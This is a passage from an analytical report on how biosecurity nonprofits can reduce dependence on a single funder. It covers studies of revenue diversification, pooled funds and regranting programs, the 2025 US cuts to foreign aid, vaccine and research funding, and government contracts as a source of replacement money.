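Other studies suggest that the choice of income sources matters more than their number. *Nonprofit Revenue Strategy and Downside Risk* (2023) used data from 2008 to 2012 and found that combining sources that don't fall at the same time can reduce volatility and extreme losses. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* found that the effect depends on which source is replaced. Replacing investment income with donations made revenue steadier and higher, while replacing earned income with donations made it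 steadier but lower. However, *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* found that diversification harmed these nonprofits' finances.

### Growing on one kind of money

Consultants at Bridgespan, which advises nonprofits, have argued for concentrated funding. In *How Nonprofits Get Really Big*, Foster and Perreault (2007) identified 144 US nonprofits founded since 1970 that had reached $50 million in annual revenue. Of the 110 with good financial data, about 90% had one dominant type of funding, such as government money or corporate gifts, which supplied just over 90% of their revenue on average.

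But a nonprofit can rely on one type of funding without depending on one funder. Population Services International, a global health nonprofit, got more than 90% of its money from the US Agency for International Development when its revenue was about $4 million. After its revenue passed $200 million, it still relied mostly on governments, but these included Germany, Britain and the Netherlands. Foster and Perreault found that the leaders they interviewed worked hard to reduce risk in this way. Foundations were the main source of funding for only two of the large nonprofits.

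Philanthropy has become more important since then. A 2024 update in the Stanford Social Innovation Review covered 297 large nonprofits founded since 1990. Gifts of $10,000 or more from foundations and individuals were the dominant source of funding for 33. Of the 28 that existed ten years earlier, 27 relied on philanthropy then too, so some organizations can evidently rely on large gifts for a long time.

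Neither study shows that concentrated funding makes nonprofits grow, because both looked only at nonprofits that had succeeded. They would have missed any that relied on one source and closed when the money stopped. A later Bridgespan study, *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding* (Kelley, Senbet and colleagues, 2025), weakens the case further. It took a random sample of 175 nonprofits working on civil rights, the environment and youth services, and found that 74% got at least half their revenue from one category and that this had no correlation with size. If small nonprofits are concentrated too, concentration can't explain much of why others became big. However, the main category did supply a larger share of revenue at the big ones (about 90%, compared with roughly 75%).

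### How far this applies to small security groups

Most of this research does not measure dependence on one donor. Choi's index divides income into four types: government grants, private donations, fees for services and investment income. An organization funded entirely by Good Ventures and one funded by 10,000 small donors would both count as fully concentrated, though only the first would lose all its income if one donor left. The null results therefore do not show that a biosecurity group gains nothing from a second foundation's funding.

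The studies are also a poor guide to closures, which matter more to a small group than an unsteady budget does. Choi included only organizations with at least seven years of reports out of nine, which removed many of those that closed early in the recession. Two other studies that Choi cites found that nonprofits with more varied income were less likely to close. But healthier organizations may also find it easier to attract several kinds of income, so diversification may not explain all of the difference.

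Security groups have fewer funding options than the charities in these samples. A clinic can charge patients and a theater can sell tickets, but an organization that wants DNA suppliers to screen their orders has few customers. Kelley and colleagues found that civil rights groups rely mainly on foundations, which fund advocacy more readily than governments or companies do. Biosecurity policy groups are probably in a similar position and will have to look for other foundations. Their small size is also a disadvantage. NC State reports that larger nonprofits recovered fastest after the three US recessions between 1989 and 2018.

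The finding that transfers best is probably the weakening of diversification in the recession, because the reason for it applies equally to donors.

### What many donors cost

Each donor takes staff time to manage. If an application, two reports and regular calls take 100 hours a year per donor, ten donors take 1,000 hours, which is more than half of a full-time job. A single donor giving the same total funding would take 100 hours. For a group of six people, those 1,000 hours are close to a tenth of all working time, and much of the work would fall on the director.

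Diversifying is hardest when an organization is already under strain. Choi cites research on human services nonprofits in Florida and New Jersey in which managers regarded diversified income during the recession as a threat rather than a safeguard, because maintaining several sources was complicated and expensive while demand for services was rising. New donors also take a long time to cultivate, so an organization that starts looking when its main funder leaves has probably started too late.

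Different donors may set conditions that conflict. One may want a group to publish everything it learns about weaknesses in DNA screening, and another may insist that it keep the details secret because they could help an attacker. The group can sometimes separate the two projects, but not if they use the same people and data.

Smaller donors may also prefer to pay for a named project, as the Carnegie-led nuclear consortium did. Nonprofit Quarterly warns that some grants don't cover the full cost of the work they require, so the organization has to add unrestricted money. If project grants cover 90% of costs, an organization with $2 million in project costs needs $200,000 of unrestricted money to break even. An organization can therefore have a low concentration index and still be unable to pay for overhead such as accounting.

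Finally, new money can displace old money. Nonprofit Quarterly gives the example of a museum visitor who buys a book in the gift shop and doesn't donate because the purchase feels like enough support. Foundations can likewise give less if they see that a grantee has found another funder. If a group gets $1 million from one foundation, then finds a new donor who gives $200,000, and the foundation cuts its grant by $150,000, the group's income rises by only $50,000. That is a poor return on the fundraising, but the group's index has fallen from 1 to 0.69, and it now has a second donor who knows its work. For an organization worried about a funder leaving, this could still be worthwhile.

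### Independent donors

Donors can share a source of wealth, an adviser or a set of political concerns, and any of these can make them leave together. For example, Bankman-Fried's fortune was the source of the Future Fund's money, ProPublica's grant and most of the money Longview expected for nuclear security. Donors with unrelated fortunes can still leave together if they follow an adviser that loses interest in a field. Political pressure or bad publicity can also make donors leave together if they worry about the same critics.

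An organization can account for this by treating donors who would probably leave together as one donor. If six donors supply 30%, 20%, 15%, 15%, 10% and 10% of its income, its index is 0.195, slightly better than with five equal donors. But if the first three all made their money at the same company, they count as one donor supplying 65%, and the index rises to 0.465, about the same as with two equal donors. The organization can repeat the calculation, combining donors who share advisers and then donors who share politics. The highest result shows which link leaves it most exposed.

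Whether donors leave independently of one another matters more than how many there are. In the common-shock example, each donor has a 14.5% chance of leaving in a given year, either because of the shock or for its own reasons. If five equal donors each had that same chance but left independently, the organization would have a 2.4% chance of losing at least half its income. With twenty donors exposed to the common shock, the chance is still 5%.

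But independent donors are harder to satisfy. Two foundations with the same adviser may accept the same report and agree about what the organization should do. A technology billionaire, a conservative family foundation and a European health charity probably won't, and the organization may have to explain its work in three ways. A small group can't do this for ten donors. Two or three independent donors are more realistic, and they are most useful if at least one gives general support and would consider giving more when another leaves.

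## Pooled funds, regranting and a wider base of donors

A small biosecurity group seldom has time to build relationships with several independent donors, so it may turn to an intermediary that already knows some. An intermediary can pool donors' money, pass one donor's money to other people who choose the grants, or advise donors who keep control of their own money. Any of these can bring new judgment to a field's funding decisions, but not all of them bring in money that would remain if the main donor left.

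### How the money moves

In a pooled fund, donors agree on a purpose, pay or pledge money to one account, and let a single team or committee choose the grants. According to Coefficient Giving, its Lead Exposure Action Fund began when a donor that had independently decided to work on lead poisoning suggested a joint fund, and twelve partners had committed more than $125 million by November 2025. Philanthropists had previously spent $10–15 million a year on the problem.

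When a donor leaves a pooled fund, the fund keeps what that donor has already paid in but may lose the rest of the pledge. Suppose five donors together put $20 million a year into a pool, and one of them provides $12 million of it. If that donor leaves, the managers have $8 million a year and must cut every grant by 60% or drop some grantees completely. Without the pool, the departing donor's grantees would have borne the whole loss. Pooling lets the managers protect the most important work, but the field still loses $12 million a year.

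In regranting, a donor gives a budget to an organization or to chosen individuals, and they decide who gets the final grants. This can be very fast, as the FTX Future Fund showed. But if the donor leaves, all the regrantors lose their budgets at once, however many there are.

An adviser recommends grants, and each donor decides whether to make them. Coefficient Giving prepares "menus" of possible grants when donors want to choose for themselves or when it thinks a field especially needs more funders. How quickly a grant is made depends on the donor. If one donor leaves, only that donor's grantees lose money, and the adviser can recommend them to its other clients, though those clients may have different interests.

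Pooling also combines the donors' decisions. Suppose a group gets half its income from a pool with five equal contributors. If one contributor leaves and the managers spread the cut evenly across grantees, the group loses 10% of its income. If the managers decide that the group's work no longer fits the pool's strategy, it loses 50%. A measure of funding concentration should therefore count the pool as five donors when assessing the risk that a donor runs out of money, but as one donor when assessing the risk of a change in strategy.

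### Who pays the intermediaries

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity program, now open to other donors, is by far the largest of these funds. It invites funders who want to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch. A March 2026 copy of the fund's page, kept by Longterm Wiki, reports more than 140 grants worth over $260 million. It lists only one partner, Good Ventures, though some donors may prefer not to appear and others may have joined since.

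Coefficient Giving has had more success with pooled funds in global health. Its $165 million Health Aid Transition Fund has support from Good Ventures, the Livelihood Impact Fund and a private donor, as Coefficient Giving (2026) announced in September.

Sentinel Bio is an independent nonprofit that makes grants and advises other donors. In November 2024 it advised a donor to give $1,076,000 in general support to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, according to Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*. The announcement describes the donor only as external and worried about future pandemics. Outsiders can't tell whether the donor's money is independent of the field's other donors, though the center could ask.

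Coefficient Giving also paid for some of the early operations of Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs funds for them. That makes Longview less independent as an organization, but its clients' money is still separate from Good Ventures' money, so they could keep funding biosecurity if Good Ventures stopped.

Founders Pledge recruits entrepreneurs who promise to give away part of what they make when they sell their companies. Its catastrophic-risk fund can therefore draw on many fortunes, although a bad year for technology companies would reduce many of them at once. There is more overlap between funders in who chooses the grants. Christian Ruhl, who used to manage the fund, was on Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team by March 2026.

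Manifund is a website where people post proposals that regrantors or members of the public can fund. This suits small, early projects better than organizations with large payrolls. Blueprint Biosecurity, which develops protective equipment, also regrants, using money from Coefficient Giving. It may find projects that Coefficient Giving's staff would miss, but if Coefficient Giving stopped paying, the regranting would end unless Blueprint found another donor.

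### One donor and twelve recommenders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the clearest example of a substantial source of funding outside Good Ventures. Its 2025 money came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and later invested in Anthropic. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains how twelve recommenders helped him allocate $34.33 million.

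Each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do for each applicant at different levels of funding. For example, a recommender may think the first $300,000 for a DNA screening group would do more good than anything else on the list, but the next $300,000 would do less good than a first grant to a mask project. The recommender's share of the money then goes to the screening group until it has $300,000, then to the mask project. Tallinn makes similar estimates of how much he wants to defer to each recommender. Software simulates many ways of dividing the money. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their estimates, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

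Under this system, a group can win a grant if a few recommenders like it a lot. SecureBio received $754,000 and SecureDNA, which makes screening software, received $1.5 million, almost entirely from recommenders in the main track. A simulated thirteenth recommender, which used the average of everyone's estimates, gave nothing to either group. That may be because the other recommenders had already given enough, but a committee that funded only what most members favored could well have given these groups less.

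Some applicants also receive a smaller "speculation grant" before the round ends. SecureDNA got $80,000 this way and SecureBio $20,000. An applicant needs a speculation grant to be sure of consideration in the full round.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is much too small to replace Good Ventures in biosecurity. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that AI work received about $29 million and biosecurity about $2.6 million. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants came to $65 million that year, 25 times as much. SecureBio and SecureDNA together received nearly 90% of SFF's estimated biosecurity money.

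But Tallinn's money can matter a great deal to a single organization. The $754,000 SecureBio received was more than half the average yearly amount of the three-year general support grant described by Open Philanthropy.

The amounts also vary widely from year to year. The rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $18 million for 2022, $42 million for 2023 and $24 million for 2024. The increase came just after FTX failed, when the field badly needed another donor. But a group that hired permanent staff relying on its 2023 grant would have faced a much smaller round the next year. For 2026, the fund expected to distribute $20–40 million, again from Tallinn.

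In 2025 the fund began offering part of its money as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. If he pledges $200,000 at a rate of one to one, the recipient must raise $200,000 elsewhere to collect it all. These pledges made up about $9.7 million, or 28%, of the 2025 recommendations. One aim is to diversify the field, and applicants who accepted a pledge got a boost in the evaluation. Some of the matching donations would probably have come anyway. A pledge is also riskier for the recipient than an ordinary grant, because a group that fails to find other donors doesn't get Tallinn's money either.

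### Does regranting diversify a field?

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, raised this question in the 2024 discussion of Good Ventures' withdrawal. He had worked for years on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and then on Lightspeed Grants, a faster grant program, partly to make the field less dependent on one funder. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund this work and had discouraged him from doing it, often in casual conversations with its staff.

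One commenter was surprised because it seemed natural for Tallinn, who already wanted to give, to pay for the programs that helped him do it. The commenter thought that if Open Philanthropy paid instead, this would look more like regranting and would not diversify the field for long, unless Open Philanthropy gave an irrevocable endowment.

Habryka replied that he had asked for money to develop and run Lightspeed, not for money to give away. Lightspeed was supposed to attract funders besides Tallinn. Habryka accepted that it was "not a crazy decision" to leave the cost to Tallinn, but said that losing Open Philanthropy's support for Lightcone's other programs was a large part of why he stopped working on Lightspeed. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have dissuaded Habryka. He wrote that when FTX appeared, "it felt like plurality was happening", and he accepted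 a good deal of responsibility for the time lost.

The commenter was right about money for grants. If Good Ventures gives $5 million to a regrantor, the field has the same $5 million, and a different person chooses the grants. Habryka was right about operating costs. If Good Ventures spends $1 million building a service that has a one-in-five chance of attracting a new donor who gives $5 million a year, the expected gain is $1 million a year, which covers the cost in the first year. Open Philanthropy evidently accepted this reasoning in some cases, because it helped pay for Longview's early operations.

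It is less clear that Lightspeed would have found such a donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund included $9.62 million of Lightspeed grants in its 2023 total at Tallinn's request, which suggests that he supplied most of the money. Lightspeed had shown that it could distribute millions of dollars, but probably not that it could attract a second large donor, though it had very little time to try.

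Coefficient Giving now pays for new funds with this purpose. In September 2026 it invited proposals for grants of $200,000 to more than $50 million, and said it would consider whether each new fund could attract and spend at least $100 million from other donors. The call covers global health and wellbeing. A similar call for biosecurity would be useful if Coefficient Giving judged the funds by how much outside money they actually raised.

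An endowment would be the surest way to make Good Ventures' money independent. Moskovitz once proposed endowing an independent regrantor. His advisers persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible for its grants, as they had blamed him for a politician he never supported. Habryka agreed that the reputational risk would remain but thought an endowment would have made the field's funding more diverse.

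It would also be expensive. An endowment that pays out 5% a year needs $1.3 billion to provide $65 million annually, the amount of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants in 2025. A fund that spent everything over five years would need about $325 million, ignoring investment returns. Such a fund would give organizations much longer to find other donors than most had after past exits, though it would not replace Good Ventures permanently.

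Having many independent funders also creates a danger, especially in biology. A hazardous experiment that nine funders refuse to support can still go ahead if a tenth agrees. If each of ten funders independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly approving it, the chance that at least one approves is 65%. Funders can reduce this risk by sharing safety standards while keeping their money separate. Signatories of NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact*, who include Sentinel Bio and the vaccine funder CEPI, promise to review biosecurity risks before making grants, check compliance afterwards and share what they learn.

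Donors can also become too similar because they use the same adviser. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* warns of groupthink if many new AI donors rely on Coefficient Giving's research. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which gave it some reason to soften its criticism. Coefficient Giving has asked other AI safety funders to correct its blind spots, which they can't do well if they fund whatever it recommends.

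Those donors may also share a source of wealth. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expected AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Pooling these donors' money would not protect grantees from a fall in AI share prices.

### A pool formed after an exit

The Carnegie-led nuclear consortium is an example of pooling after the main donor has left. Its members choose grants together, according to Axios, so an applicant can reach several funders with one proposal. But a rejection also comes from all of them, and the applicant can then try Longview or Founders Pledge separately only if they have money outside the pool. Before the consortium, an applicant that Carnegie turned down could still go to either one.

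The consortium made its first awards nine months after announcing its commitments. That is reasonable for a new group of funders, but an organization with six months of reserves would have closed before then. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) describes a competition that Carnegie ran alone, which also took about nine months, so pooling didn't make the awards noticeably slower. Most of the delay came from the four years between MacArthur's notice and the consortium's formation.

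Biosecurity funders could avoid most of that delay by agreeing in advance on an application form and on how they would share the cost of emergency grants. They would not have to pool money until a major funder left. Coefficient Giving's process is already quicker than the consortium's. According to *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, its 2026 biosecurity call asked for no more than 500 words by May 11 and promised a response by the end of June.

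### Why larger foundations stay nearby

Big health and security foundations fund work close to this field. Wellcome, a British health foundation, is funding research on surveillance of climate-sensitive infections, according to Brown Pandemic Center's *Global Charitable Foundation Wellcome Awards Grant to Pandemic Center for Groundbreaking Work* (2026). MacArthur gave $100 million to Sentinel, an outbreak-detection project covered by The Chronicle of Philanthropy and unrelated to Sentinel Bio. That award exceeds all of Coefficient Giving's 2025 biosecurity grants combined.

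Health foundations probably prefer this work because natural diseases are already killing people and a funder can count the outbreaks that a project finds. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that changes in the risk of catastrophic bioterrorism are much harder to measure, so its staff rely more on judgment. A foundation board without a specialist in the subject has little basis for making those judgments.

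Security foundations have the expertise but less money. Carnegie's nuclear program has averaged about $4 million a year over four decades. It has still moved into biology by supporting a fellowship on reducing biological threats in Africa, which the Brown Pandemic Center announced in *Backed by an Award from the Andrew Carnegie Foundation* (2026).

Good Ventures may also deter other foundations simply by giving so much. They would then know little about the field if Good Ventures left.

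An organization can improve its chances of getting funded by asking each foundation to support the part of its work that fits that foundation's priorities. A sequencing network that looks for engineered pathogens also finds natural ones, so a health foundation might pay for it. A security foundation might support work on the Biological Weapons Convention. It is harder to find funders for tests of AI models, because they don't fit well with either health or security philanthropy.

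### What small donors can do

Small donors can support work that a large donor avoids for political or personal reasons. Someone who gives $500 does not have to defend every grantee to journalists, as Moskovitz felt he did. Small gifts also usually come without restrictions, so they can pay for an accountant or the last month of a salary. If a thousand people give $500 each, the organization receives $500,000, and losing any one of them would not threaten it.

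Small donors don't need a research staff either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists organizations that the fund's recommenders would fund beyond what Tallinn gave. A small donor can follow that list, or give to a group with an unclaimed matching pledge and bring in some of Tallinn's money.

Small donors can't easily replace a large grant. SecureBio would need about 2,700 people giving $500 every year to match its general support from Coefficient Giving, and would have to spend some of that money finding them and keeping in touch. Small donors are more useful for keeping a few key people employed while the organization looks for a larger donor.

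Jeff Kaufman, who directs SecureBio's detection work, argued in December 2025 that if a lot of money was going to arrive the next year, donations made before then would do more good. His argument favors small donors giving early to organizations that the new donors are likely to support. Small donors have less reason to hurry when funding work that the new donors will probably avoid, and more reason to keep funding it.

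## The 2025 cuts to US biosecurity and global health security funding

In 2025 the US government closed its main foreign aid agency, the US Agency for International Development (USAID), in less than six months, whereas MacArthur had given its nuclear grantees about three years to prepare. On January 20, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid, and within days officials told many recipients to stop work they had already begun. USAID stopped running aid programs on July 1.

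Other cuts affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks and responds to outbreaks, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The administration also canceled projects at the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays for emergency vaccines and drugs. Some of these cuts were much easier to reverse than others.

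| Mechanism | Main case | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Agency closure | USAID, July 2025 | The State Department took over the remaining programs |
| Contract cancellation | BARDA's mRNA vaccine projects, August 2025 | The government let some late-stage contracts finish |
| Grant termination | About $11 billion in pandemic-era public health grants, March 2025 | A court blocked the cuts in the states that sued |
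| Staff cuts | About 2,400 jobs at the CDC, announced in March 2025 | The CDC recalled several hundred people |
| Unfilled office | White House pandemic office, empty by the end of June 2025 | The White House reopened it in spring 2026 |
| Withdrawal from an international body | World Health Organization (WHO), ordered in January 2025 | The withdrawal took effect on January 22, 2026 |
| Budget proposal | A cut of about 40% to NIH for 2026 | Congress rejected it |

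In June 2025 a federal judge ordered NIH to restore hundreds of research grants, but in August the Supreme Court let NIH withhold about $783 million while the researchers pursued their claims in another court. A laboratory whose grant is withheld needs other money to pay salaries during the lawsuit.

### Foreign aid

In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the administration had canceled 83% of USAID's programs. Congress had given the agency about $700 million for global health security in the 2024 budget year. This money helped other countries run laboratories, train staff and detect outbreaks.

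The closure of USAID also hurt agencies that stayed open. Christopher Braden, the acting head of the CDC's center for emerging infections, told a conference in November 2026 that the closure had cut off half of the CDC's funding for malaria control. The CDC then dismantled its division of parasitic diseases and malaria, as Davis (2026) reports in *U.S. Government Officials Discuss Efforts to Advance Global Health Priorities*. Some of the work moved to other divisions, but many of the specialists left.

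In September 2025, Rubio introduced a replacement, the America First Global Health Strategy, which he presented as a remedy for "inefficient and wasteful" programs. Under the strategy, the United States negotiates health agreements directly with other governments. Within a year, 35 countries had signed (Cullinan 2026, *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One*). Ghana, Zimbabwe and Namibia refused, mainly because the United States wanted sensitive health data. The administration has also refused further aid to South Africa for political reasons. These disputes leave gaps in outbreak detection, because a new pathogen could appear in a country that has no agreement.

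Congress held global health funding roughly constant, but the administration left billions of dollars unspent, according to a report covered in Common Dreams' *Health Aid Cuts in Secret Trump Deals Will Inflict 'Preventable' Death, Disease* (2026). One dispute concerned $600 million for Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries. CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, reported in *Quick takes* that Rubio told lawmakers he wanted to resolve the dispute.

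The courts have not forced the administration to spend everything Congress approves. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let it withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid that was due to expire within days. Nonprofits therefore can't count on receiving money Congress has appropriated, and the field's income can fall even if Congress approves the same amount every year.

### The mRNA vaccine projects

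On August 5, 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that BARDA would wind down its development of mRNA vaccines. These vaccines give the body instructions for making a fragment of a virus, which prompts an immune response. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million.

The $500 million probably overstates what recipients lost, because HHS's list includes proposals from Pfizer and Sanofi that BARDA had not yet funded. HHS also ended existing contracts with Emory University and the company Tiba Biotech, and removed the mRNA work from several others. It let some final-stage contracts continue and said the decision did not affect the department's other uses of mRNA.

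In May 2025 HHS had made a separate, larger cancellation, revoking a contract of nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. That December the international vaccine funder CEPI agreed to provide up to $54.3 million, about 9% of the canceled contract, for the vaccine's final-stage trial. This helped keep the most advanced part of the work going but did not restore the US government's right to buy the vaccine.

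Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He wanted to move the money to other types of vaccine, including those made from whole viruses. The COVID-19 vaccines' protection against infection fades within months, but they protected people much better against severe illness. US regulators have since approved an mRNA flu vaccine, as CIDRAP reports in *First mRNA flu shot gets FDA approval*.

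Kennedy's argument also leaves out speed, the main reason to fund mRNA for biosecurity. Developers can design an mRNA vaccine within days of learning a pathogen's genetic sequence. They usually need longer to make a whole-virus vaccine because they have to grow the virus first. That delay might be acceptable for seasonal flu, but it could be very dangerous in an outbreak of a new or engineered pathogen.

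### Officials who left

Congress created the White House pandemic office in 2022 to coordinate preparation across the government. Nikki Romanik, who helped lead the office under President Biden, describes its decline in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*. The office once had more than 20 experts, but only six remained when Trump became president, and all six had left by the end of June 2025. Gerald Parker, who handled biosecurity at the National Security Council, resigned in July, leaving the White House with no senior official responsible for pandemics or biosecurity.

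Romanik has an obvious interest in defending the office, but the staffing figures are hard to dispute. The administration reopened the office in spring 2026, after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By July, a year after the last of its old staff had left, it was still almost empty. It had two employees, compared with 15 in 2024, according to SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). The figure of 15 and Romanik's "more than 20" probably refer to different dates or kinds of staff.

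Leaving the office empty saves very little money, so the loss would barely show in a table of budget cuts, even though the office had led the domestic response to bird flu and mapped the government's spending on vaccines, drugs and tests. Policy nonprofits also lost some of the people most likely to use their work. A proposal for screening DNA orders, for example, has little effect if no official has the time and authority to act on it.

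NIH's infectious disease institute (NIAID) told staff to remove biodefense and pandemic preparedness language from its website, CIDRAP reports in *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. The order did not itself end any grants, but a researcher deciding whether to spend months on an application would reasonably wonder whether the institute still wanted such work.

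The US withdrawal from the WHO affected the organization's funding and US access to outbreak information. In his order, Trump cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, political influence by member states and unfairly high US payments. The United States had been its largest contributor, giving about $1.28 billion over 2022 and 2023. Other governments can replace some of that money. US officials can still get outbreak reports through direct contacts, but the United States no longer takes part as a member when countries agree on rules for sharing information.

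### The administration's own plans

The administration continued to support some biosecurity measures despite the cuts. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It also proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers, and that a federal center test advanced AI models for national security risks, including biological ones.

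Trump ordered a revised DNA screening policy by August 2025, but it did not appear until November 5, 2026. In the meantime, his administration cast doubt on the 2024 policy being replaced. The new rules are stricter. According to NTI, violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. But the policy binds only federally funded laboratories, so cutting research grants also reduces the number that have to follow it.

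The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, a summary of an August 2026 Washington Post investigation, describes several other efforts. A former health official who led COVID-19 vaccine development in Trump's first term is now at the Pentagon, working on ways to use AI against pandemics and biological weapons. OpenAI has briefed the White House and several agencies on biological risks. A White House official said the commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing" and called Biden-era policy limited, but did not answer questions about staffing.

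The Army plans to prepare soldiers by 2035 to fight through biological attacks, according to Tucker (2026), in *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it*. BARDA also has a new competition for antiviral drugs that work against whole families of viruses. In August 2026 it added $50 million, bringing the total to $150 million (ASPR, *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners*, 2026).

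Together, these plans favor defense, treatments and rules for federally funded laboratories. They do much less to replace USAID's work with laboratories and health ministries abroad, where a natural outbreak is more likely to begin.

### What Congress has decided

Congress gave NIH slightly more for 2026 than the year before, although Trump had proposed a 40% cut. University centers that planned layoffs based on the proposal alone would have acted too soon, but they still needed to plan for grant terminations despite the agency's support in Congress.

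For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* recommends about $210 billion in base discretionary funding for those departments and related agencies. The committee also released a foreign aid bill that includes global health, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026). Neither bill has become law, so funding is still unsettled.

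Agencies are operating under a stopgap law that runs to December 11, 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend it to March 19, 2027. The amendment would also provide full-year funding for Congress, military construction and veterans' programs, but not for the main health agencies. Stopgap laws generally continue the previous year's spending and prevent agencies from starting new programs. A nonprofit hoping for a new federal grant could therefore wait several more months, even if Congress eventually approves the money.

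### What happened to universities and nonprofits

Johns Hopkins University announced in March 2025 that it would cut more than 2,200 jobs after losing over $800 million in USAID funding. About 1,975 of the jobs were in other countries and 247 in the United States. The cuts affected its school of public health, a center for health communication and Jhpiego, an affiliated nonprofit that works on health care abroad. Most of this work was not biosecurity in the narrow sense, but health workers and laboratories that handle ordinary diseases are often the first to detect an unusual one.

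In 2022 NIH committed about $577 million, an average of $64 million each, to nine university and hospital research centers that were developing drugs against viruses with pandemic potential. NIH ended the funding in March 2025 on the grounds that the COVID-19 pandemic was over. That reason applied to only part of the centers' work, because they had also been working on other viruses.

In August 2026, nine institutions won $2.5 million each in the first stage of BARDA's antiviral prize. Four of them, Emory University, Stanford University, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and Hackensack Meridian Health, had each led one of the nine centers. The government had partly returned to funding antivirals after 17 months, about as long as Good Ventures took to reopen some of the areas it had left. But each prize was only about 4% of the average earlier award. A center that had let its chemists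 go would have to rebuild its team with much less money and compete again for the next stage.

Emory had also lost its mRNA contract in August 2025. The new prize is for antivirals against the family of viruses that includes dengue and Zika, so it does not restore the canceled project. HHS "restructured" military collaborations involving the Access to Advanced Health Institute, a nonprofit vaccine developer in Seattle. The announcement gives no sum for the institute, whose loss could have ranged from a change of technology to the end of a major project.

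Organizations that lost federal money had few other governments to turn to. The head of Gavi argues in *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons* that donor governments are cutting aid to pay for conventional defense just as AI makes biological threats worse. Gavi depends on those governments, so it has a strong incentive to warn about this. But if the argument is right, donor governments are cutting aid at the same time, and having several of them as funders gives an organization little protection.

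Some of these organizations have probably approached private donors instead. AI-biosecurity organizations rely mostly on private money, so they probably lost fewer federal grants than university health centers. They could still suffer indirectly, because Good Ventures also funds global health. Greater need in global health does not automatically reduce funding for biosecurity, but small policy groups now have to compete for donors' attention with clinics that have lost half their budgets.

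### How much private donors could replace

The federal losses are much larger than private biosecurity funding. The two rounds of mRNA cancellations total about $1.1 billion, 17 times the $65 million in biosecurity grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2025.

That comparison is somewhat unfair, because large contracts usually pay out over several years and some of the $1.1 billion was never awarded. The full sum spread evenly over five years would be $220 million a year, which is still more than three times Coefficient Giving's 2025 total and more than it had given in 2026 by early September.

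The USAID figure is easier to compare because it covers one year. Suppose all other private donors together gave as much to biosecurity in 2025 as Coefficient Giving did, for a combined total of $130 million. To replace $700 million a year without cutting anything else, private donors would have to raise their giving to $830 million, more than six times as much. They would also need staff in dozens of countries and the cooperation of health ministries.

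Private donors could afford to replace some of the smaller losses. A team of 20 policy experts would cost about $5 million a year, at $250,000 each in salary and overhead. A foundation could hire every former member of the White House pandemic office for that amount. The team could track outbreaks, study gaps in the vaccine stockpile and publish advice, but it could not order federal agencies to work together, read classified intelligence or decide what the government buys.

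Donors can probably do more by preserving work that the government might fund again. If a laboratory has lost a $10 million grant, $1 million could keep five key scientists employed for a year and maintain its samples and data. That would be worthwhile if a new federal program is likely to open, as the antiviral prize did, but otherwise it would only delay the layoffs.

Advocacy offers the largest possible return. If a $2 million campaign had a 1% chance of restoring $700 million for one year, its expected gain would be $7 million. That probability is only an illustration, and advocates can rarely show that they changed a budget. After 2025, they also have to persuade the administration to spend the money Congress approves.

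## Government grants and contracts as replacement funding

In August 2025, the month BARDA dropped its mRNA vaccine projects, another part of the US government signed an agreement with SecureBio to test what AI models can do in biology. British and European agencies buy similar work. Public money could therefore replace some of a departing donor's funding, but it usually comes with more conditions than a private grant and often arrives later.

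### Four ways to pay

In the United States, a grant supports work that serves a public purpose, usually work the recipient has proposed. A cooperative agreement is similar, but agency staff take a substantial part in the project. Under a contract, the government buys something for its own use. DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide to US defense purchasing, defines other transactions as legally binding agreements that are not standard contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. An agency can use other transactions only if Congress has authorized it to do so.

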